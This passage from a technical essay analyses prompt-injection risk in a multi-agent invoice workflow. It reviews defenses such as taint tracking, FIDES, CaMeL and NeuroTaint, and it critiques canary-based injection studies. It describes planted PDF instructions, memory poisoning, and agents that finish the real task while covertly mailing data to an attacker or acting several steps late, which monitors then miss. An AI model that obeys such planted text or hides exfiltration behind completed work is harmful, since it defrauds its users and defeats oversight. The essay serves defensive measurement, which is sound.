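The tree makes this practical by breaking a rare event into more common ones. At 18 losses per 10,000 invoices, testers would need thousands of ordinary runs to see even a few losses. A hundred corrupted PDFs are enough to estimate the summary's rate of 0.4 to within about ten percentage points. This test can't estimate the 0.01, which depends on suppliers and attackers. The 0.4 may also be an average of different rates, because an agent that summarizes faithfully will repeat a supplier's typing error nearly every time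 but may ignore a planted instruction. With enough data, typing errors and planted instructions should be separate branches.

Attackers also undermine the probabilities because they choose where to strike. A corrupted PDF leads to a loss 14.4% of the time and a corrupted memory record 36% of the time. These figures are the Birnbaum importances of the two entry points, and they matter more to an attacker than how often each has occurred. The memory path accounts for only a fifth of the current risk, but an attacker who found a way to write to memory would prefer it. A persistent attacker may also need only one success, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. If ten corrupted PDFs arrive and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a loss is 1 − 0.856¹⁰, or about 79%.

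Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for dangerous interactions even when no part has broken. In their example, a user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers, revealing the reason. A fault tree could include this path, but an analyst who asked how each part might fail could easily miss it, because every tool worked as designed.

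In STPA, the analyst lists the people affected and what they value, such as privacy, and defines a possible loss for each value. The analyst then asks what behavior could cause each loss and writes a requirement to prevent it. Doshi and colleagues convert the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce, for example that no email may contain details private to someone other than its recipient. In a formal model of the calendar agent, a checking program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with them in the bounded sequences of steps it searched. They have not yet tested the approach on a working agent. STPA can help an analyst find missing branches of the fault tree, but it gives no probabilities, so it can't replace the fault tree calculation.

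### Little published work on agents

Few researchers have applied these safety methods to language-model agents, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to present a classical fault tree for a working agent with measured probabilities. The closest is *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which examines whether adding redundant agents makes a system more reliable. It borrows its failure logic from HiP-HOPS, which builds fault trees from a system's architecture but needs exact failure rates from data sheets. Agents have no data sheets, so the study gives each agent a range instead of an exact rate and combines the ranges in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and their conditional probabilities. This produces a range for the whole system, which analysts can trace back to the evidence about each agent, the mix of tasks and the rule for combining the agents' answers.

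It is probably more honest to use ranges for the invoice tree too. If the summary's rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and agent B's from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected losses range from about 6 to 35 in 10,000 invoices. A company deciding whether to buy insurance might find that range too wide to be useful, but all of the risk still passes through agent B at every value in it.

Other work covers parts of the problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from each part's possible failures to their consequences. It lists failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. For agents, it adds failures of planning, action and communication. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analyses, treating the language model, the software that validates its output and the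 engineer on call as parts of one control system.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, by Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), could help analysts choose basic events. The study examined 385 faults sampled from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 software projects, and sorted them into 34 types. Mismatched data formats were the root cause of 28% of the faults, and changes in software the project depends on caused 22%. These percentages can't be used directly as probabilities in a fault tree, because they are shares of reported faults, not measures of how often each fault occurs per run. The study also looked for faults, symptoms and causes that tend to occur together, but occurring together doesn't establish that one leads to another.

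## Following untrusted data with taint tracking

A fault tree estimates how often agent B will adopt a false account number. Before a particular draft goes to the bank, the company also needs to know which parts of it came from outside. Taint tracking can show this because it labels untrusted data and carries those labels over to everything derived from it.

### Taint in ordinary programs

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) divides a taint policy into rules for introducing taint, passing it on and checking it. TaintCheck, which Newsome and Song published in 2005, has a component for each: TaintSeed, TaintTracker and TaintAssert (Jana, *Taint tracking*, lecture slides). TaintAssert checks sinks, the sensitive operations that tainted data must not control. One example is a jump, an instruction that determines which code runs next.

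Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the rules with a program of three lines:

1. Double the user's input and call the result x.
2. Add 5 to x and call the result y.
3. Jump to address y.

If the input is 20, x is 40 and y is 45. The input is the source, so it gets a label. The result of a calculation is labeled if any value used in it is labeled, so x and y are labeled too. At line 3, the program is about to run code at an address an outsider picked, so the checker halts it.

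A tracker can overtaint, labeling data that doesn't come from the source, or undertaint, missing data that does. Fixing one often causes the other. The network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of each incoming packet to look up a printing function in a table. The programmer wrote the table, so a tracker that checks only the looked-up value finds no taint, even though the sender chose the entry. In a less careful program, an attacker could use that gap to run the wrong code. Tainting every value looked up with a tainted index closes the gap, but it also raises an alarm in every non-trivial run of tcpdump.

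Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics for taint tracking. Every item belongs to a security class, and the model specifies which classes may flow into which. The join of two classes, written ⊔, is the lowest class that both may flow into. If a program computes b from a₁, …, aₙ, the flow is secure only if the join of their classes may flow into b's class. With two classes, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), T may flow into U but not the reverse, so T ⊔ U = U, and any result computed from an untrusted input is itself untrusted.

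Denning also separated explicit flows, in which a program copies or calculates with data, from implicit ones. For example, if b starts at 1 and the program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who reads b afterward can tell whether a was 0, although the program never copied a. This is true even when a is not 0 and the assignment never runs. A tracker can cover implicit flows by adding the condition's label to everything that depends on the condition, but this requires information about what the program would have done on the other branch. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a tracker can't get this information by watching a single run.

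Following implicit flows also spreads labels much further. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured label creep, the gradual spread of labels through a running program, and found 45.4% less of it with plain taint tracking than with a stricter monitor that also followed implicit flows.

### Why language models break the propagation rule

In the three-line program, the tracker can see that y depends on x and on nothing else. A language model has no such visible structure, since any word it writes may depend on any word in its context. The only rule that never misses a flow is to join the labels of everything in the context and give the result to everything the model writes. In the invoice workflow, this has the following effect:

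1. Agent A starts with the company's instructions, so its context is T.
2. It opens the supplier's PDF, which is U. Its context is now U for the rest of the run.
3. Everything in its summary is U, including a heading it would have written anyway.
4. Agent B reads the summary from shared memory. If the memory keeps labels, B's context becomes U as well.
5. B's payment draft is U. A policy that requires trusted payment details blocks it.

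The same thing happens with a legitimate invoice. In the fault tree example, 100 of 10,000 PDFs contained a corruption. The sound rule would raise 10,000 alarms, 99% of them about harmless payments. Every label would be correct, because every draft depends on an outside document, but the labels would not help find the 100 corrupted PDFs.

Rearranging the agents limits the spread of labels only a little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks in which some tool calls introduce a label that nothing can remove. Their labels mark sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but combine by the same rule. In one setting, with five agents and 20 tool calls per task, sending all messages through a central coordinator instead of letting agents communicate directly raised the share of labeled calls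 by about five percentage points. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even with ideal connections, labels spread to calls that had not introduced them. The simulation contained no language model, so it doesn't show how often real agents would fail.

### FIDES hides untrusted data from the planner

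FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, enforces label rules while the agent runs. It starts from a basic planner with this loop:

1. Add the latest message to the conversation history, and join its label with the history's label.
2. Send the history to the model. The reply gets the joined label of everything sent.
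3. If the reply is a tool call, compare the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy. Stop if they violate it.
4. Run the tool. Its result, and anything it writes to storage, gets the joined label of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

On its own, this loop lets one untrusted result make the whole history untrusted, so FIDES adds a step before the first one. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the history, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the history stays trusted. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software substitutes the real value, with its original label, just before the policy check. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body.

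When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can send the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. It can also inspect the variable directly, which adds the variable's label to the history. A policy may make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, since a single bit leaves little room for a planted instruction.

In the invoice workflow, FIDES would keep the PDF's text away from the planner, so the planted line could not make it email the price list. The line could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong account number. A policy that checks only how the agent chose the tool would let that payment through, because the user asked the agent to pay the invoice. The policy must also require a trusted account number. That rules out any number from a PDF, so the company would have to take account numbers from its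 supplier register.

This stricter policy also blocks corrupted data that contains no instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such data as a separate kind of attack and gives attacker-supplied financial values as an example. The policy also blocks a number mistyped in the PDF. But it would allow a wrong number from the register, because "trusted" describes where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

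Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
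| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, policy checks cut the basic planner's task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES with checks reached 50%. Most of the loss with FIDES came from hiding data in variables, which lowered completion by about 24 percentage points, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names. The checks lowered it by roughly another 10. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models may well recover much of that loss. They can't recover tasks that the policy is meant to refuse, such as the many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

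Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

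The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent called may still learn something about secret data that influenced the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such implicit flows too would forbid nearly every public action after the agent reads confidential data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that such a guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they normally are for a language model.

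### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading anything

In FIDES, the planner chooses each step after seeing the previous result, or at least its variable name. Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates control from data more sharply. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that each policy is a short Python function that examines the tool and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

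For an invoice, the plan might be to extract the supplier and amount, look up the supplier's account and draft a payment. The planted line arrives after the privileged model has written the plan, so it can't add an email step. It can still change an extracted value, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance.

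CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this form still includes features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, such as exceptions that redirect a program while it runs. CaMeL also applies each policy to one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* points out that such policies can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as that someone eventually reviews every blocked payment.

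A fixed plan can contain conditions, which reintroduces implicit flows. Suppose the plan is to pay today if the invoice is marked urgent. The account and amount may be trusted, but the supplier decides when the money leaves. *SPA* (2026) handles this with an idea that Denning credits to Fenton, a label attached to the program's current position. Every step inside a condition inherits the label of the data the condition depends on, so the payment would count as untrusted. *SPA* also stores labels with saved items, so the labels carry over to the user's next request.

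### NeuroTaint looks for flows afterward

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that audits the trace but does not block any actions. It builds a provenance graph, in which each node is a tool call and each edge shows that data may have passed from one call to another. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the taint labels with it and restores them when an agent reads the entry, even days later.

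For every sensitive call, NeuroTaint follows the graph back to the untrusted sources that could have reached it. It then looks for signs of each source in the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

- an exact search for a canary, a unique string added to the source in advance
- a comparison of the characters that the two texts share
- a comparison of meaning, using numerical representations of the texts
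- the same comparison for each part of a long source, so that a short planted passage doesn't get lost in it

If all of these fail, the source may still have influenced the decision even though none of its words remain. NeuroTaint replaces the source in the history with a neutral placeholder and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call. The judgment is a prediction, since NeuroTaint does not run the agent again.

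To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data is supposed to reach or influence the sensitive call in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92% and a recall of 94%. FIDES, used as a detector, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
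|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied wording | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Flow: reworded over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Flow: influence on a decision only | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Flow: other | 28 | 1 | 18 |
| No flow: source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in every shared-topic case, where an agent reads a page about a subject and then writes about the same subject without drawing on the page. It can't distinguish text based on the page from text that merely resembles it. Such cases are common in office work, but they make up only 7% of the benchmark's scenarios without a flow. If they made up half and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 92% to about 65%.

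NeuroTaint normally treats two texts as matching in meaning when their similarity reaches 0.60, but Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the scenarios without a flow, the detector was less sensitive in the cases where any alarm would have been false. A company auditing its own traces wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use. The published formula for shared characters also allows gaps between them, so almost any short argument would match a long web page, though the program presumably does something stricter.

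Recall also depends on the agent. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, and recall fell to 55% with Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's labels record the flow that each scenario was designed to produce, so if a stronger model ignores the planted text, the benchmark may count a flow that never happened as one that NeuroTaint missed.

### Comparing an auditor with an enforcement system

FIDES flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart. These rates are a poor measure of its value as a safeguard, because an enforcement system has to refuse a call whenever untrusted data might have shaped it. TaintBench counts such a refusal as a false alarm if the data turned out to have no effect. FIDES also hides data to prevent some flows from forming, so in those cases there is no flow to detect.

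The 92 misses are harder to explain. Under Costa and colleagues' algorithm, every call that a model chooses after reading untrusted text inherits the untrusted label, so the labels should capture the text's influence on decisions. Labels on stored data should also survive from one session to the next if the memory keeps them. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES, as they tested it, relies mainly on source and sink labels and known paths between tools. It raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks. The most likely explanation is that they tested a simplified version or connected it incompletely. On two older benchmarks, which score unsafe actions rather than flows, NeuroTaint and FIDES did almost equally well.

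A fairer test would score an enforcement system on the attacks it stops and the legitimate tasks it still allows, and an auditor on the harmful flows it finds while someone can still act on them. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same timing problem in ordinary software, where a tracker may raise an alarm only when the program uses a corrupted address, long after the attacker overwrote it. NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so a company could audit each payment before the bank's cancellation period ends. The audit would then be the last step where the failure could be caught, if someone reads the result in time. If the agent had emailed out a price list instead, the audit could only document the leak.

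### From possible influence to actual influence

**A taint path shows that untrusted data could have influenced an action**, but not that it did or that the action was harmful. A genuine invoice leaves the same path as a fraudulent one, and in both cases NeuroTaint would correctly report that the account number in the draft came from the PDF.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance research, separates influence from support for this reason. In its graphs, one kind of edge records that an item affected a decision, and another records that the item justified it. A false memory entry can cause a payment without justifying it. Even with complete tracing, somebody has to compare the number with the supplier register to judge harm.

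Rerunning the agent without the suspect text can test whether the text had an effect. *AgentSentry* (2026) does this when a tool returns a result, using replays that have no outside effects. It combines the original or masked user request with the raw or cleaned tool output. If the agent proposes a payment even when the request is masked, but stops when the output is cleaned, the tool's output is probably the reason for the proposal. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's proposed call with the calls from a parallel "shadow" run. It instructs its judging model to treat anything the shadow run did as safe by definition, so an attack that misleads both runs gets through.

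The result of this test depends on what the tester removes. If the tester replaces the whole PDF with a blank page, agent B has no invoice to pay and the payment disappears, whether or not the invoice was genuine. The tester has to remove only the planted line and see whether the account number changes. A typing error leaves no suspicious line to remove, so the tester would have to replace the wrong number with the correct one. Removing one source at a time, as NeuroTaint does in its predictions, can also miss a cause. If the false number appears in both the PDF and an earlier email, deleting only one of them leaves the account number unchanged, so neither seems responsible.

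A model can also act differently on identical input, so two runs may differ by chance. If agent B adopts the false number in half of its runs whether or not the text is removed, a single run with the text and a single run without it would still differ half the time. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests replacement actions, deals with this by also replaying the agent's original action from the same point as a placebo. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests a memory entry with three pairs of runs, each starting from the same restored state with the same random seed, and takes a majority vote. With only three pairs, the vote would wrongly identify a harmless entry as the cause about 16% of the time in the example above, if the runs were independent.

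*GIF* (2026) avoids reruns by measuring how much small changes to the model's internal representation of a passage shift the probabilities of its output. This gives a degree of influence instead of a yes or no, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an online service usually lacks. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that uses the causal test as a defense. It estimates which inputs influenced a reply, then has the model rewrite the reply with only those inputs. The new reply can safely drop the labels of the excluded inputs, because the model wrote it without seeing those inputs.

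## Counting how far a marked injection gets, stage by stage

A taint path shows that a planted line could have reached a payment. To learn how often such a line gets that far, and where it usually stops, testers plant similar lines in many test inputs and count how many get through each stage. A stage's pass rate is the share that get through, out of the corrupted inputs that reach it. The fault tree for the invoice workflow requires these rates.

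### Marking an input and following it

In the invoice workflow, a test could go like this:

1. Put a canary, a unique string, in the planted line of each test PDF. Use a new string for every run, so that leftovers from one run can't turn up in the next.
2. Log every tool call with its arguments and result, including each read and write of shared memory, and note which agent made it.
3. After the run, search the log for the canary at each boundary and record a yes or no.
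4. Run the same task with clean PDFs, to see whether the agents can do the job at all and whether the search raises false alarms.
5. For each stage, divide the number of runs that passed it by the number that reached it.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang uses four stages. An injection is "exposed" when the canary appears in a tool result, "persisted" when an agent writes it to memory, "relayed" when a second agent reads it there, and "executed" when it appears in the arguments of an outbound tool call, such as the text of an email. Wang labels each run with the furthest stage reached. This label summarizes the run but can hide which earlier stages the canary passed through. If agent A emails the canary out directly and then writes a clean summary to memory, the run counts as executed although the canary never persisted. Recording a separate yes or no for every stage is safer.

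Suppose a hundred marked PDFs go through the workflow with a simulated bank, and the results happen to match the probabilities in the fault tree.

| Stage | Reached it | Passed it | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A opens the PDF (exposed) | 100 | 100 | 100% | 96–100% |
| A's summary contains the canary (persisted) | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31–50% |
| Agent B reads the summary (relayed) | 40 | 40 | 100% | 91–100% |
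| B's draft contains the canary | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% |
| The draft passes the payment rule (executed) | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58–92% |

The later intervals tend to be wider because fewer canaries get that far. Multiplying the pass rates gives 16%, the same as 16 out of 100. The tester should calculate the interval for the whole chain directly from those 16 runs out of 100, which gives 10% to 24%. Multiplying the lower ends together, and then the upper ends, would give a needlessly wide range of about 6% to 30%.

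### Zero out of twenty is not zero

The table uses Wilson intervals, named after the statistician who published them in 1927. For k passes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The formula in most introductory courses, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when k is zero, which would mean that 20 runs without a pass prove the attack never works. Wilson's interval instead runs from zero to z²/(n + z²). For 20 runs the upper end is 3.84/23.84, or 16%, so a tester can't rule out that the attack gets through about one time in six. If the true rate were 16%, 20 runs without a pass would still happen about 3% of the time. Getting the upper end below 1% takes 381 runs without a pass.

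Even that covers only chance variation between similar runs, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Repeating one payload at temperature zero, a setting at which a model almost always chooses its most likely next word, makes independence doubtful. The runs may be near copies of each other, so twenty of them could give little more information than one.

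### What Wang found

Wang's first version, from the end of March 2026, covered 764 runs. The second added tests with PDFs, audio and pairs of different models, bringing the total to 950. The third, from April 9, keeps the same headline figures. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every test involved summarizing a document and emailing the summary to someone.

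In one set of tests, agent A read a poisoned web page and saved a summary to memory, and agent B acted on the summary. Both agents ran on the same model. The canary reached agent A in every run.

| Model | Runs | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

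With GPT-5-mini, the canary passed the summary stage in 3 of 20 runs (15%, interval 5% to 36%). It then passed both later stages in all three of those runs, but three runs are compatible with any pass rate above 44%. The Claude models have no pass rate for the later stages because no canary reached them.

The tests with mixed pairs begin to fill that gap. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary of a poisoned PDF and GPT-4o-mini read it, no canary entered memory in three runs. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, the canary reached an outgoing report in two of three runs. Wang infers that Haiku filters planted text when writing to memory but not when reading from it, and recommends taking particular care in choosing the model that writes to shared memory. The claim about writing has fair support, because no canary persisted in 40 text runs with the two Claude models, so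 the upper end of the interval for the persistence rate is just under 9%. The claim about reading rests on three runs, with an interval of 21% to 94%. Those runs show that a model can pass on from memory what it would not have written there, but not how often this happens.

### One model at 0% and at 100%

Wang also varied the channel through which the planted text arrived. The table gives executed runs out of all attacked runs without a defense.

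| Channel | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory at the start | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page, then a summary in memory | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Tool result | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Request to raise access rights first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

DeepSeek never acted on text that was already in memory and always acted on text in a tool result. The intervals are 0% to 14% and 68% to 100%, so small samples can't explain the difference. Someone who tested only one of these channels would have judged the model either safe or defenseless, depending on which channel they chose.

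Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results, but this is hard to reconcile with the PDF tests. In all nine runs with DeepSeek as agent B and no defense, it read the planted text from memory and acted on it. The writer was DeepSeek in six of those runs and GPT-4o-mini in three. Perhaps the wording of the record or the agent's position in the workflow matters more than the channel.

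Overall success rates can also mislead because they depend on how many runs each channel gets. Wang reports an overall rate of 53% for GPT-4o-mini, but the model executed the planted text every time in three channels and never in the fourth. If each channel counted equally, the rate would be 75%.

All runs were at temperature zero, and 17 of the 20 cells in the table came out at exactly 0% or 100%, as would be expected if the runs were near copies of one another. The same results recurred in batches up to 17 days apart, which rules out a temporary fault in the service but doesn't make the payloads more varied. The payloads were undisguised, which Wang thinks explains the near-zero results in the last row. All five models have since been superseded, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting what a current agent would do.

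### How long between reading and acting

A log with step numbers also shows how many steps a monitor would have to stop the leak. Compromised runs of GPT-4o-mini typically sent the canary out one step after reading it, and never more than two, so a monitor that inspects what the agent has read would have to react before the next tool call. DeepSeek usually took two or three steps, but sometimes finished the legitimate task before acting on the planted text, up to 12 steps after exposure. A monitor that stopped checking after two steps would miss those runs.

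Many compromised runs also completed the user's task. In these runs, the agent sent the proper report to the supervisor and then sent a second one to the attacker, so anyone who checked only that the report had arrived would have recorded a success. Compromised GPT-4o-mini runs made 1.26 report calls on average, compared with 0.57 in clean runs. A rule allowing one report per task would have caught many of these compromised runs without a language model.

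Wang looked for an earlier warning by measuring the agent's drift from its task, defined as how much the words in each step differ from those in the task description. At step 1, the distance was 0.563 in clean runs and 0.571 in attacked ones. At step 2, it was 0.714 and 0.747. The distance in attacked runs rose to 0.868 only at step 3, when the agent was already sending the canary out. The clean runs had no third step, so the published gap of 0.154 is between step 3 of the attacked runs and step 2 of the clean ones. An extra email might have raised the distance even if it had been harmless.

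A classifier trained on 21 features of the traces seemed to do better. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful run above a harmless one, was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But it had partly learned to recognize the models, and on a type of attack left out of its training, its AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57. Wang concludes that drift is useful for investigating harm afterward but not for preventing it.

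### Counts that don't add up

Several totals in the second version disagree. The channel table contains 412 runs, while the overall results list 428 for the same category. GPT-4o-mini has 28 successes in 56 runs (50%) in one place and a 53% success rate over 60 runs in another. Wang reports full exposure in "764 attacked runs", but 256 of these were clean controls with no injection. The abstract describes every model as fully exposed, but GPT-5-mini never opened the file in the PDF tests, so it was not exposed there.

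The tests of defenses have larger problems. Wang reports eight runs for each combination of four defense settings, two models and two channels, which would take 128 runs, but lists only 80. One of the defenses, a filter that scans memory writes for suspicious keywords, fails in the first experiment and succeeds in the second. Wang attributes the failure to text already in memory, which never passes through the filter, but the listed failures come from the other channels. In one of those channels, agent A itself copies the planted text into memory, and the filter scans such writes.

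With PDFs, all six attacks on DeepSeek succeeded without the filter and none succeeded with it, a clear effect at least for those payloads. For GPT-4o-mini with hidden white text, the filter blocked six of six, but only one of three attacks had succeeded without it, so there may have been few successful attacks to prevent. Different wording in the two experiments might explain the contradiction. A developer should treat the filter as untested until someone runs it on the developer's own workflow.

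The contrast between 0 of 24 and 8 of 8 holds despite these discrepancies, but they make an overall figure such as 53% unsuitable for a fault tree.

### When the string and the instruction part ways

Searching for a canary detects only whether the exact string survived, so it can miss an injected instruction that an agent has paraphrased. If agent A drops the string but writes "a copy should also go to the outside archive", the search will show the injection stopping at the summary, even though agent B receives a usable instruction. The Claude models could have left such paraphrases in some of the summaries from which they removed the canary, though Wang describes those summaries as clean. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues more generally that string matching fails when two attacks share a structure but no words.

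The opposite error also occurs. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles in the PDF tests, the canary reached agent B in all six runs, but B sent it out in only one. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini sent the canary out in all three runs. Wang guesses that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini kept the string but softened the wording of the instruction around it. An agent that quotes the canary in a report while warning about it would also count as compromised. Wang inspected 22 compromised runs and found no such case, but the channel table lists 49 compromised runs.

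Ordinary software can also remove a canary. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which uses canaries to trace agents to their operators, measured how many survived when web pages were processed for a model. Simple processing kept almost all of them, and every visible canary in the comparison survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model extracted the text. Testers should look for the canary in what the model received rather than in the original page.

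One remedy is to choose a canary that the harm depends on. In the invoice workflow, the false account number can be its own marker. If an agent rewords everything else but keeps the number, the search still finds it, and if the number changes, the money can't reach that account. The search should ignore spaces and punctuation, which agents often alter. The method also works for honest typing errors. It doesn't work for a planted request to email the price list, because the request can achieve the attacker's aim in any wording.

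For such cases, testers have to score meaning. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) planted text in documents to make assistants store false memories about their users, and counted a memory only if it matched the intended meaning. The attack succeeded up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in only 15 of the 200 cases designed to affect later actions. So newer models don't necessarily filter what they write to memory, and they differ widely.

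In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also count a paraphrase if the stored rule still specifies when it applies, to what, and with what effect. They then remove the original text and give the agent an ordinary task in a new session. Across four agent setups, agents followed the retained rules in 59% to 76% of cases. On average, they followed the rule, finished the task and showed no visible anomaly in 56% of cases. These percentages include only cases where the rule was already in memory. Retention is also easier in this test than in ordinary reading, because the first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a working convention, and the tester may follow up once if the agent hasn't saved it.

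### Runs that never met the injection

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates runs in which the agent read the planted text and resisted it from runs in which the agent never read it. Rashidi ran GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks, each designed around three tool calls. He put a hostile instruction in the result of the first call, then repeated the tasks with the instruction in the result of the second, and so on up to the fifth. The last column below gives a Wilson interval for the runs in which the agent read the instruction.

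| Position of the injection | Runs | Exposed | Followed | Share of all runs | Share of exposed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% | 44–84% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% | 25–84% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% | 8–64% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0–49% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0–79% |

Across all runs, the attack succeeds three times as often at the first call as at the second, but across exposed runs the two rates are almost the same. Most of the drop comes from agents that finished early and never made the second call. At the fifth call, the published interval of 0% to 16% is calculated as if all 20 runs were evidence of safety, although 19 of them never got there. With only one exposed run, the true rate could be almost anything. Dividing by exposed runs avoids counting runs that ended early as resistance,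 and the resulting rate remains usable if the agent later gets longer tasks.

Rashidi suggests that agents may resist better once they have settled into a task. The falling share among exposed runs fits this, but the intervals overlap so much that the decline could be chance. The tasks that reach a third or fourth call may also differ from those that end after one call.

The exposure counts are also weak because Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of steps instead of checking for the planted text. An agent that uses the tools in a different order can encounter the text sooner, and a programming error meant that five combinations of task and position never delivered it. A canary in the tool result would have shown directly whether the agent had received the text. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) suitably defines exposure as beginning at the first step whose context contains the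 injected tool output.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections at any position. With the injection at the first call, however, nine of its 20 runs made no tool call, so the planted text never reached the model. Haiku resisted in all of the other 11 runs, a sample small enough to allow a true rate of following the injection of up to 26%. Given those 11 runs, Rashidi goes too far in predicting that the rate would climb toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use its tools.

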